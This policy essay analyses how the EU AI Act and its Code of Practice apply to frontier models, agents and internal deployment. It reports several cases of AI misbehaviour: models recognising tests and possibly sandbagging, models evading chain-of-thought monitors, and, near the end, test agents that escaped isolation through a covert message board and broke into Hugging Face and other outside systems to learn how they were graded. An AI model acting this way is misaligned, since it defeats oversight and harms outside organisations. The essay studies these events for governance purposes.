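California and South Korea set their thresholds at 10^26 floating-point operations of training compute. Of the 25 models on Epoch AI's list with a numerical estimate, only xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 exceed that figure. Raising the EU threshold to 10^26 would have greatly shortened the list in 2025, though newer models are larger.

Whether raising the compute threshold would be an improvement depends on the purpose of the systemic-risk tier. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which implies raising the threshold regularly. But developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same compute, so a new model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP is likely to be more capable than GPT-4, which used about 2 × 10^25. If the tier is meant to cover any model that poses a fixed danger, such as helping someone create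 a pathogen, raising the threshold would exempt models more dangerous than those lawmakers had in mind. The Act defines the tier relative to the most advanced models, which favours raising the threshold, but its list of large-scale risks is a reason for caution.

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept these weaknesses. Erben and colleagues argue that compute is still the best available first filter, because a developer can estimate it before training and outsiders can in principle check it. Compute also rises with cost, so the duties fall on companies with the most resources. Anthropic, for example, spent tens of millions of dollars training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Epoch AI puts at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. A capability test might describe the danger better, but nobody can run one before the model is trained. Compute seems a reasonable way to decide which developers the AI Office should look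 at first, provided the Commission is willing to designate models that pose systemic risk but fall below the threshold.

For now, applying the compute threshold depends on what companies report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes a November 2026 open letter in which three advocacy groups, joined by researchers including Stuart Russell, asked the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims about compute. Erben and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing trade secrets. Public information allows only rough estimates of compute. When Epoch AI tested its estimates from benchmark scores against models with known compute, they were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is accurate enough to place Grok-3 above the threshold but not to classify a model near it.

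## What the safety duties require of a frontier release

Article 55 briefly sets out duties on evaluation, risk reduction, incident reporting and security. Evaluations must include deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave, but the article specifies no test, pass mark or level of security. That detail is in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), in its chapter on safety and security. When the chapter came out, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest account yet of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

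OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is a useful example for these steps. OpenAI has signed the Code, the model almost certainly belongs to the top tier, and it came out on 17 November 2026, three and a half months after the Commission could begin enforcing the duties. The main public record is OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model. Outsiders can compare the card with the Code, but they cannot determine whether OpenAI complied, because the Code also requires OpenAI to give the AI Office documents that the public does not see.

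### The framework and the four named risks

A signatory first needs a Safety and Security Framework, a general document on how it manages systemic risk across its models. The framework must define risk tiers and describe the safeguards each one triggers. It must also justify the company's criteria for acceptable risk and estimate when the company will have a model above the highest tier it has reached. The company must finalise the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model and at least two weeks before releasing it. For GPT-6.2 Astra, that meant 3 November at the latest. The company must send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

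OpenAI's public equivalent is its *Preparedness Framework*, the current version of which dates from April 2025. It has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model at the High level until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk, and at the Critical level it requires such safeguards during development too. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

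OpenAI adopted this framework before the Code existed, so the requirement to have one probably changed little. The Code adds the forecast, which the public framework does not contain, and a regular self-assessment. At least every twelve months, a signatory must check whether its framework is still adequate and record any failures to follow it. A company that takes the Code seriously will therefore have to document lapses it would rather leave unrecorded.

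Next, a signatory draws up its own list of risks that could be systemic, which must include four that the Code names. For each risk, it writes scenarios of how the harm might happen. OpenAI's public ratings only partly match the four named risks.

| Risk named in the Code | Nearest category in OpenAI's framework | Rating of GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Biological and chemical | High |
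| Cyber offence | Cybersecurity | Critical |
| Harmful manipulation | None | None |
| Loss of control | AI self-improvement, which covers part of it | High |

OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories in April 2025 and said it would address that risk through its rules for model behaviour and use. This does not breach the Code, because a company can analyse manipulation in the documents it sends to the AI Office. But people outside the Office have no rating to show them how OpenAI judged the risk.

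Self-improvement here means the ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI's framework sets the High level at the equivalent of giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model at that level that OpenAI has released outside the company. Pistillo (2026) points out in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* that the Code lists the ability to automate AI research among its sources of systemic risk. A model that does AI research well probably matters most inside the company that owns it, and lawyers still dispute how far the Act applies there.

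### Testing the model

Samwald and colleagues require a signatory to gather evidence from sources other than the model, such as incident records and research literature, then run evaluations, model how the harm could occur, estimate the risk and keep monitoring after release. The signatory must complete the whole process at least once before the model goes on the market. During development, it need only run lighter tests, at points it chooses in advance, such as a given amount of training compute.

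The biology tests illustrate what this involves. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes one in which the model predicted the results of 21 unpublished experiments from seven academics. In another, run by the outside group Sequitur Research, the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms, which stood in for dangerous ones, in a simulated laboratory. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested the model separately. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version scored about 61% on a practical virology test on which human experts score 21.6%.

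Such percentages depend on choices that the Code leaves to the tester. Suppose a model faces 100 questions about dangerous biology, refuses 40 and gets 36 of the other 60 right. Counting refusals as failures gives a score of 36%. SecureBio excludes refusals, which would give 60%. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted them as successes in a capability assessment of the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, which would give 76%. OpenAI's method is the most cautious, because it assumes that the model could have answered correctly. Two companies that both follow the Code could still report very different scores for equally capable models.

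### When a model recognises a test

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the card, highlights OpenAI's finding that the new model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, meaning that it more often seemed to know it was being tested. GPT-6 Astra already did so frequently. The trade publication Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found signs of awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples when the model was set to reason at length.

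A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in ordinary use, or deliberately do worse than it can, which researchers call sandbagging. This casts little doubt on the Critical rating for cybersecurity, because a model cannot fake a skill it lacks. It casts more doubt on the biology rating, because the conclusion that the model is High and not Critical rests partly on what it failed to do. Mowshowitz notes that the model's results on some biology tests fell slightly, and worries about sandbagging in general. SecureBio also found lower scores on two of its benchmarks and higher scores on others. Ordinary side effects of training could explain these changes, but the scores alone cannot rule out sandbagging.

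The evidence on loss of control is weakened most, because much of it is good behaviour during tests. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as its predecessor on most alignment evaluations, which test whether a model acts as its developer intends. Mowshowitz argues that if tests become more misleading over time, similar scores mean that OpenAI is losing ground. OpenAI has accepted part of the problem, writing in an update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings" and that readers should consider the awareness findings alongside the results.

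The Code has several provisions that address sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during testing. It lists a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested as a possible source of systemic risk. Testers must use state-of-the-art methods that reduce the chance of deception, such as giving the model better tools or further training to reveal hidden abilities. A signatory must also leave a safety margin for errors in its assessment. Suppose a company requires stronger safeguards once a model can complete 50% of a set of weapons-related tasks, and a model completes 35%. If its testers think sandbagging could hide 20 percentage points of ability, the model's true level might be 55%, and the company should apply the stronger safeguards.

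If the company later has reason to think its assessment no longer holds, it must reassess the model and update its report to the AI Office. The Code also refers to the precautionary principle for risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess. But it does not specify how much awareness makes a test worthless, and it does not require a company to delay a release when its tests become less reliable. The company decides how large a margin to leave for the uncertainty.

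Monitoring could in principle make up for weaker tests, but it too is becoming less reliable. OpenAI uses other AI systems to check a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, for signs of misconduct. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra could underperform on tests undetected when researchers pushed it to, and could sometimes evade monitors during sabotage tasks. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is better still at evading this monitoring in some tests. OpenAI responds that the GPT-6 Astra findings came largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, and that the model was less likely than an older one to break security restrictions. OpenAI also monitors what models do. Forkast reports that GPT-6 Astra was easier to monitor from its actions alone than the older model, so monitoring actions may remain more reliable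 than monitoring the chain of thought.

### Who decides what risk is acceptable

Under the Code, a company may release a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable under criteria it has written itself. For each of the four named risks, those criteria must include measurable risk tiers that refer to capabilities, with at least one tier above the model's current level.

GPT-6.2 Astra shows how much this leaves open. OpenAI rated the model Critical for cybersecurity, the top level in its public framework. According to OpenAI, a Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI still released the model, with what it calls its strongest safeguards yet. Unless OpenAI uses different tiers for the AI Office, it should have had to define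 a new one above Critical, but outsiders cannot check whether it did.

The main criticism of this arrangement, made by Martino Lena, is that the AI Office enforces definitions that providers largely control. Deciding which error to prefer, or when to stop testing, can look like a technical result when it is a judgement about how much danger is acceptable. For example, according to Lena, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra although its reasoning had become harder to monitor, and said it would not accept a further loss of monitorability. Ten weeks later it released a model that was better at evading monitors in some tests. OpenAI may have a measure by which monitorability did not decline overall, but it would have chosen that measure itself.

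OpenAI's framework also allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Even if these conditions make abuse less likely, requirements that depend on what competitors release are hard to reconcile with a fixed level of acceptable risk.

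Other companies besides OpenAI also have low standards. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria based on risk management in other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%, and the companies generally set no numerical limit on the risk they would tolerate. The criteria are stricter than the Code and the study came before enforcement began, so a low score is not evidence of a breach. The scores do suggest that the Code could require much more of companies than they chose for themselves, if the AI Office interprets terms like "state of the art" strictly.

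The defence of the Code is that companies only propose the criteria. Article 55 is binding law, and a company that follows its own framework can still violate Article 55 if the framework is too weak. The AI Office can ask for the reasoning behind the criteria, reject it and require changes. Because the Office receives documents from several companies, it can also ask one company why it tolerates a risk that its competitors do not.

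This defence is right about the law, but it depends on the AI Office being willing to say what level of risk is too high. An inspector can easily show that a test is missing, but needs their own standard to argue that a company tolerates too much risk from cyberattacks, because neither the Act nor the Code sets a numerical limit. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points at which developers make such judgements about risk and require each provider to explain its choice at each one. That would make companies easier to compare, though the Office would still have to decide which choices are unacceptable.

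### Safeguards, security and outside testers

If a company finds the risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards and assess the model again. OpenAI did something like this before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra. It found in testing that the model was in some respects worse than before at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards), so it changed which high-risk requests the model refuses. Mowshowitz says the problem was only partly fixed.

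SecureBio's work gives the clearest public example of outside testing that changed a model before release. OpenAI trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and uses separate filters to block them. SecureBio received access on 26 October and tested a version with the biology filters switched off. SecureBio asked it for help evading the checks that companies use to avoid making dangerous DNA to order. Earlier models had refused every such request without the filters, but this version refused only 2.1%. SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on 30 October, and OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all the requests. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release.

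With the filters on, every version refused throughout, so ordinary users would probably not have got this help from the uncorrected model. The second layer matters because someone might bypass the filters and because OpenAI can switch them off for trusted customers. It is less clear whether the Act contributed to the correction, because OpenAI used outside testers before the Code existed, and SecureBio had also assessed GPT-6 Astra.

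The Code generally requires companies to get an independent outside evaluation of a model before release. It makes exceptions when the model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or when the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. It does not give any particular institute a right to test. Martino Lena reports that Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to its model Mythos 5.1 before release. Under the Code, Anthropic could have met the requirement with a different evaluator.

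On security, a signatory must specify which attackers it is protecting the model against, including outside groups without state backing and its own insiders. The Code counts the model itself as an insider, since it might try to copy itself out or sabotage the company's work. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one whose parameters are already free to download, because stealing it would gain an attacker little. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI disclosed stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model, and monitoring of everything the model does internally. It did not publish enough detail for outsiders to judge how well these measures would withstand a determined attack, which is reasonable, because the same detail would help the attacker.

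The AI Office should get that detail in the Model Report, the main document that the Code requires for each model. The report describes the model, the tests, the safeguards and any outside evaluations. It must also explain why the company considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions that conclusion would no longer hold. A system card may contain much of the same information, but the company decides what goes into it. The Code requires companies to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risks.

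A signatory must send the AI Office its Model Report by the time it releases a model. If it sends an interim report by then, it can send the full version up to 15 business days later. The Office therefore does not approve models in advance. On the day GPT-6.2 Astra became available, the Office might have had the complete reasoning behind the release for only a few hours, or might not have received it yet.

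### Who has signed and what signing is worth

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are small developers whose models are probably not in the top tier, so the safety chapter does not apply to them for now. xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta is still not on the list, and neither are the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba.

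Companies that refuse to sign the Code still have to meet the duties. The European Commission states that xAI must show that it meets the transparency and copyright duties by "alternative adequate means". Meta would have to do the same for the safety duties, and could present its existing Advanced AI Scaling Framework as its method of compliance. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggested that such companies compare their measures with the Code and explain the gaps, and warned that they might receive more requests for information. The Code has therefore become the reference point even for companies that reject it. Schwab and colleagues record a disagreement about whether it will also become one outside Europe.

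Signing the Code does not oblige the AI Office to presume that a company complies with the Act, as following an official standard would. Martino Lena writes that signing does create this presumption, but the Code itself states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. If the Office thought that OpenAI's biology tests were too weak, OpenAI could show that it had followed each measure, and the Office would probably concentrate on checking this. But the Office could still conclude that the tests fell short of Article 55.

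Signing the Code lightens a company's administrative burden and gives it a better idea of what the regulator expects. The Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. That seems a fair exchange for a company that already does most of what the Code requires. A company that doesn't, and refuses to sign, is betting that the AI Office will lack the time or evidence to examine its alternative way of complying.

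### Agents built on the model

The Code covers models, but customers increasingly use models like GPT-6.2 Astra inside agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little human supervision. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's experiments in which its model Claude ran a small shop from a vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to employees who asked and promised to deliver products in person. A later version at the offices of the Wall Street Journal lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

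Suppose a European newspaper buys a similar agent from a software company that built it on GPT-6.2 Astra. The three companies share the responsibility. OpenAI, as the model's provider, has the duties under Article 55 and must give the software company documentation about the model. Samwald and colleagues also expect the provider to consider, as far as it can foresee, what software others will connect to the model and how much computing power will be available when it runs. OpenAI should therefore test how the model behaves as an agent with tools, as well as how it answers questions.

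The software company is the provider of the agent, so it must comply with the bans and the transparency duties for systems. The newspaper is the deployer and has few duties beyond obeying the bans, because running a vending machine is not a high-risk use. The Act does not require any of the three to stop the agent from selling at a loss.

If the newspaper instead bought an agent that screens job applicants, the software company would have to meet the high-risk requirements from December 2027, including those on accuracy, robustness and human oversight. The newspaper would have to follow the instructions for use and assign someone to supervise the agent. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that these requirements suit agents. A measure of accuracy works for a single decision but is of little use for a task of several hundred steps, and a human supervisor can hardly follow a system designed to work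 unsupervised.

They object more broadly that the Act divides duties between companies that each see only part of what happens. OpenAI knows how it trained and tested the model, the software company knows which tools the agent can use, and the newspaper sees what the agent does from day to day. Documentation passes some of this knowledge down the chain, but a fault can arise from the combination even when each company has done its part. The Act also divides supervision between the AI Office and a national authority.

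The division of knowledge is less complete when the developer runs the model on its own servers. OpenAI said in September that it was checking all use of GPT-6 Astra with tools, including use by outside customers, for signs of misaligned behaviour. It could therefore notice a fault in the newspaper's agent before the newspaper did, and the Code's duty to monitor a model after release gives it a reason to look. A company that offers its model for download can't check use in this way, so the objection applies in full to agents built on such models.

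## Models used only inside the company that made them

The Act clearly applies to GPT-6.2 Astra because OpenAI has released it in Europe. It is much less clear whether the Act applies to internal deployment, where a company keeps a model for its own staff.

The most capable models are all used only inside the company for a time. Pistillo notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. He also cites an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that in early 2026 the best internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones. Two months is a long time in this industry, since only ten weeks separated GPT-6 Astra from GPT-6.2 Astra.

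Unreleased models can already affect people outside the company. Retraction Watch reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The Record reports that on 30 November Anthropic published four papers with results that an internal Claude model had found about lattice cryptography, a kind of encryption designed to resist quantum computers. One paper describes a new attack. A panel called the Cryptography Incident Review Group found that the attack does not break the current US standards, but the panel expects the attack to improve.

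Companies also use their best models to build the next ones. In 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that had made it more efficient to train the models it runs on. OpenAI aims to build a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, has called letting AI train itself "the ultimate risk". Pistillo summarises the worry that each generation could speed up the next until people can no longer understand or control the result.

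A company that built AGI would probably use it internally first. The company might never sell it, either because release seemed too dangerous or because using it for research was worth more than selling it.

### The case for coverage

California's law on frontier AI expressly mentions internal use, but the EU's Act does not. Pistillo's May 2026 analysis is a chapter of the Cambridge Commentary, a scholarly guide to the Act. Its general editor, Christoph Winter, said in an announcement by the Institute for Law & AI that many of the most important provisions on frontier AI have more than one reasonable interpretation. The Act's treatment of internal deployment is a good example.

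Pistillo's strongest argument concerns AI systems. Under Article 2(1)(a), the Act covers a provider that puts a system into service, including for its "own use in the Union". A Californian company that gives engineers in its Dublin office an internal coding assistant seems to qualify. The definition of an AI system does not require outside users.

A coding assistant used only inside the company does not count as high-risk, so the company would have to obey the Act's bans and little else. The duties to manage the risk of losing control of AI apply to the model inside the assistant, and only if the company has placed that model on the market.

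Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Pistillo finds this the most persuasive argument that the Act covers models used internally. To be useful inside a company, a model needs tools, permissions and computing resources, and adding them turns it into a system, so few internal uses would involve a model on its own.

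Pistillo also considers a broader reading of "placing on the market". The phrase depends on supply "in the course of a commercial activity", which the Commission's general guide to product rules describes as providing goods in a business-related context. A 2023 regulation on deforestation counts use in a trader's own business as commercial activity. On this reading, a company could place a model on the market by giving it to its own employees. Pistillo doubts this reading because it strains the ordinary meaning of the words and removes most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service. Lawmakers used both terms for systems but only "placing on the market" for models, which suggests they meant the difference to matter.

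To support the broad reading, Pistillo cites an example from the European Commission's guidelines of a model "used for internal processes". But the full example applies only if the company could not provide a product or service to others without the process, or if the process affects the rights of people in the EU. A model that screens every message to a public chatbot would probably meet the first condition, and one that ranks applicants for jobs in Dublin would meet the second. A model that proves theorems for its owner's mathematicians would seem to meet neither.

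Finally, Article 2(1)(c) covers providers and deployers outside the EU if their system's output is used in the EU. Pistillo's example is a foreign company that runs an AI research system abroad and shares the results with its staff in Europe. This provision, too, mentions only systems, so it does not impose the duties on models. Its scope is also hard to limit. Cryptographers in Berlin can read and apply Anthropic's November papers, and if that counted as using the output in the EU, the Act would cover almost any system whose work somebody publishes. A court would probably look for a narrower meaning.

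### The exemptions

Article 3(63) defines general-purpose models to exclude any model used for research, development or prototyping before it is placed on the market. This weakens the case that the Act covers internal models more than an ordinary exemption would, because a model outside the definition cannot belong to the systemic-risk tier. Recital 97 limits the exclusion to models whose "sole purpose" is such work, but the article does not contain those words.

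The Act's general exemption for research, testing and development, in Article 2(8), ends when a provider places a system or model on the market or puts it into service, according to the text reproduced by ETO Agora, an online archive of AI laws. Pistillo points out that the exemption concerns work on a model, not work done by one. It may therefore apply while a company is training a model, but it ends once staff start using the model for their ordinary jobs, because the company has then put a system into service. He leaves open whether the exemption covers all of training or only part of it.

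Article 2(6), the provision that matters most for AI research, exempts a system or model that a company has "specifically developed" and deployed for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Pistillo reads "specifically" and "sole" strictly. On this reading, a model used both to prove theorems and to draft contracts has more than one purpose, so the exemption would not cover it even when it is proving theorems.

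Pistillo also argues that research aimed at a product is not "scientific" in this sense, because Recital 25 treats the two separately. The Act defines neither, so he borrows from REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product research can extend to full-scale production. He infers that both the scale and the purpose of the work matter. On his reading, training a model to deceive people in order to study deception in a controlled setting would be scientific research, while looking for ways to use chips more efficiently in training would be product research. An internal model that helps build the company's next commercial model would therefore not be exempt.

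### How well the provisions fit together

Pistillo reconciles these provisions mainly by when each applies. Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply while a company is developing a model. It begins to apply when the company puts a system containing the model into service, whether for customers or for its own staff. After that, only tools built purely for science are exempt. This reading gives each provision an effect. It also avoids the odd result of the Act covering an internal tool built on a small specialised model but not one built on a far more capable general-purpose model.

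However, this reading depends heavily on Recital 97, and recitals cannot override the articles. Pistillo relies on this principle when he rejects Recital 109, which seems to excuse anyone who merely uses a model for scientific research. A company could make the same argument against his reading, because no article says that building a model into an internal system places it on the market. He answers that the EU's Court of Justice allows recitals to clarify what an article means. The Commission repeats the rule from Recital 97 in its guidelines, so the AI Office would presumably accept it, but a court might not.

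The same recital contains an exception that Pistillo quotes only in a footnote. According to the text on ai-act-law.eu, the model duties do not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for serving third parties and do not affect people's rights. That would exempt much internal deployment. But the next sentence says that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", which most naturally means that the exception does not cover them. On that reading, Pistillo's conclusion survives the exception for frontier models, but not for smaller ones. The objection based on Article 3(63), which a company's lawyers would probably raise first, remains unresolved.

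The comparison with chemicals is the weakest part of Pistillo's argument. AI has no obvious equivalent of a tonne, and he concedes that some research is both enormous and plainly scientific, such as the work at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. EU data protection law, which he also mentions, counts applied and privately funded research as scientific. Purpose is also hard to use as a test, because a company may study how a model works out of curiosity and use the findings to train a better one six months later.

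In another footnote, he identifies a possible loophole. Article 2(6) exempts either systems or models, so a company might build a special research system around an ordinary general-purpose model and claim the exemption for the system alone. An automated AI researcher could well be made this way. If the claim succeeded, Recital 97 would help little, because the system that was supposed to bring the model within the Act would be exempt.

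More guidance could settle some of this. Interoperable Europe, a Commission website, reports that stakeholders have asked for clarification of the research exemptions, particularly for pre-clinical research and medical products. But an AI company's research on its own models raises different problems, which guidance for drug developers may not solve.

Pistillo is probably right about a frontier model that staff in Europe use for everyday work. His case is weaker for a model used in AI research, the use that matters most for AGI.

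### Duties before a planned release

People often confuse whether the Act covers a model that its developer never releases with whether a developer has duties while it is still developing a model it intends to release. Even if the Act did not apply at all to models that are never released, a company could have to assess risks while training a model it plans to release.

The Commission made clear in September 2026 that a provider's duties for an advanced model it plans to release apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement" (reported in Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns general abilities from a large amount of data. The 2025 guidelines cover the same period, during which companies are expected to assess and reduce systemic risk continuously, with more thorough checks before important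 decisions.

The legal basis is less clear, because Article 2(8) exempts development before a model reaches the market. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the AI Office had promised to clarify the duties during development, but the guidelines contain no significant explanation. One plausible interpretation is that a company becomes a provider when it releases the model, and must then be able to show that it managed the risks from the beginning.

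Suppose a company plans to start training a model in February using 5 × 10^25 FLOP, give its staff access in June, and release the model to customers in October. In the Commission's view, the company should notify the AI Office before training begins and start assessing the risks when it does. If the company has signed the Code, it must also run lighter tests at points it has chosen in advance. The Code allows a company to tie these points to changes in who can use the model, so June would be a sensible time for one. The full assessment must be complete before October.

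Suppose that in September the company decides the model is too dangerous to sell and keeps it for its own researchers. Article 3(3) defines the provider of a model as a company that places it on the market. On a strict reading, the company never became the provider, so the duties it had been following since February never applied to it. It would then have fewer duties for this model than for a less dangerous one that it sold.

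The Commission would presumably resist this conclusion. But Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts disagree about how far the AI Office can use its powers on a model that is still being tested. The dispute became urgent when several models escaped from tests in 2026. The Office's powers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model are also of little use if the model was never on the market.

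### Automated AI research under the Code

The Code addresses internal use more than the articles of the Act do. In the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories agree to write safety frameworks that take into account all the models they are developing or using, as well as those they sell. Under another provision that Pistillo quotes, they may continue to develop or use a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. In theory, a company whose model improves quickly during training might therefore have to stop before it had anything to release.

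The Code also covers the use of models in AI research. A company's Model Report must describe how the model has been used "in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models" and outline how the company intends to develop it further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. Recital 110 of the Act gives these requirements some legal support because it lists models training other models as a possible source of systemic risk.

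If GPT-6.2 Astra is helping to train its successor, OpenAI should therefore have told the AI Office. But the Model Report is due at release, so a company that uses a model only for its own research never reaches that deadline. The deadline for a full risk assessment also depends mainly on placing the model on the market. The chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, so it cannot determine whether a company with an unreleased model is such a provider.

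If a company plans to sell its model in Europe, the Act would first apply to AGI through a notification the company files before training, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. If the company has no such plan, whether the Act applies depends largely on where its staff work and what it sells later.

### California, Dublin and the successor

If a Californian company builds a very capable internal model into a research assistant that only its staff in California use, and the assistant's output stays there, the Act almost certainly does not apply. The company has supplied nothing in the EU, and the statement that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the duties does not remove the need for a connection to the EU.

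If the company sent some of the assistant's output to Dublin, Article 2(1)(c) might cover the assistant, but the company would probably be its deployer, not its provider. To be the provider, the company would have to place the assistant on the market or put it into service, and the Act defines both by reference to the EU. A deployer has few duties for a system like this, and none under Article 55.

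The position is different if the company gives 50 engineers in Dublin access to the assistant for their daily work. The company is then supplying a system for its own use in the EU, and under Recital 97 the model inside it counts as placed on the market. If the model is in the top tier, the company must meet the safety duties. It could argue that the model is still in development, but the AI Office would probably have the better case if the engineers had relied on the assistant for months.

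The Dublin office's access would be a fragile basis for regulating AGI, however. The company could avoid the duties by never giving the office access, and would lose only some productivity. The model would be just as capable, and a loss of control in California could do Europeans as much harm. Cutting off the 50 engineers later might not end the duties, since a model is placed on the market only once and the Commission thinks the duties last until the model is retired.

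In the last variant, the internal model stays in California but helps to build a successor that the company sells in the EU. The internal model writes much of the code, produces training data and grades the successor's answers. The Act clearly covers the successor, but whether it also covers the internal model depends partly on how the two are related. If the successor is the internal model with further training, the European Commission would treat the two as one model, and the duties would date from the original training run. If the company started with a new pre-training run, they are probably separate models.

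If the internal model and its successor are separate models, the AI Office could argue that the internal one fits the guidelines' example of internal processes that are essential for providing a product, since the company might well have been unable to build the successor without it. The company would reply that "providing" a product means supplying it to customers, not building it, and that Article 2(8) exempts development. That reply seems strong, but it would be weaker if the internal model were still used after the release, for example to check the successor's conversations for misuse.

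According to the European Commission, a provider's risk assessment must consider sources of risk that stem from a model's development. If an internal model wrote its successor's training data or safety tests, it could have introduced errors or even sabotaged them. Either would be a risk of the successor, so the AI Office can demand information about it. This is probably the Office's most practical way to examine automated AI research, because it would not have to show that the Act covers internal deployment. But it works only if the company sells a successor in Europe, and by then the internal model may have been doing research for months.

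## The 2026 test escapes and the first enforcement

Between April and September 2026, three companies' models broke into outside organisations during tests, or their developers discovered earlier break-ins. These incidents became the AI Office's first major enforcement problem, and they happened at the stage of development where the Act's coverage is least certain.

### How the models reached outside organisations

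The earliest known break-ins involved Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the first to April. The models were doing exercises that required them to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the test environment. The models broke into the systems of three real organisations, which they mostly took to be part of the exercise.

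The three models behaved differently when they saw signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7, the oldest, eventually recognised this in all four runs but carried on. Mythos 5 reasoned that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. Software it published ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model stopped its attack once it concluded that the target was real.

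Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. They were rare, occurring in six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed. But Anthropic found them only in late July, when the events at OpenAI prompted it to check its records. Neither of the two victims it had reached by the end of July had noticed anything.

OpenAI's incident was larger and harder to blame on a faulty setup. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in May and June the company began training several research models that it did not intend to release. For many of the tasks, it had blocked the models from using the internet or communicating with each other. On 12 May, an agent left a note in a shared software store asking other agents for a missing file. Agents gradually began using the store as a message board, and on 26 May one used it to reach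 the internet. Soares reports that in May OpenAI's models also escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software for the Ruby programming language.

An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the people who handled a resulting outage in early July did not know about the message board or understand its importance. They fixed the faults they found and restarted the tests. The agents rebuilt the message board by 8 July, and from 10 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, and obtained some private data. They then took control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. An OpenAI security alert went off on 19 July, 68 days after the first note, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

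METR investigated the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research, another independent group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be finding out how the test was scored. OpenAI gives a similar account, in which most of the agents had already obtained the answer by cheating but believed that the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the attack did not raise the agents' scores.

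The tests probably made this behaviour more likely. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier methods the longer they worked.

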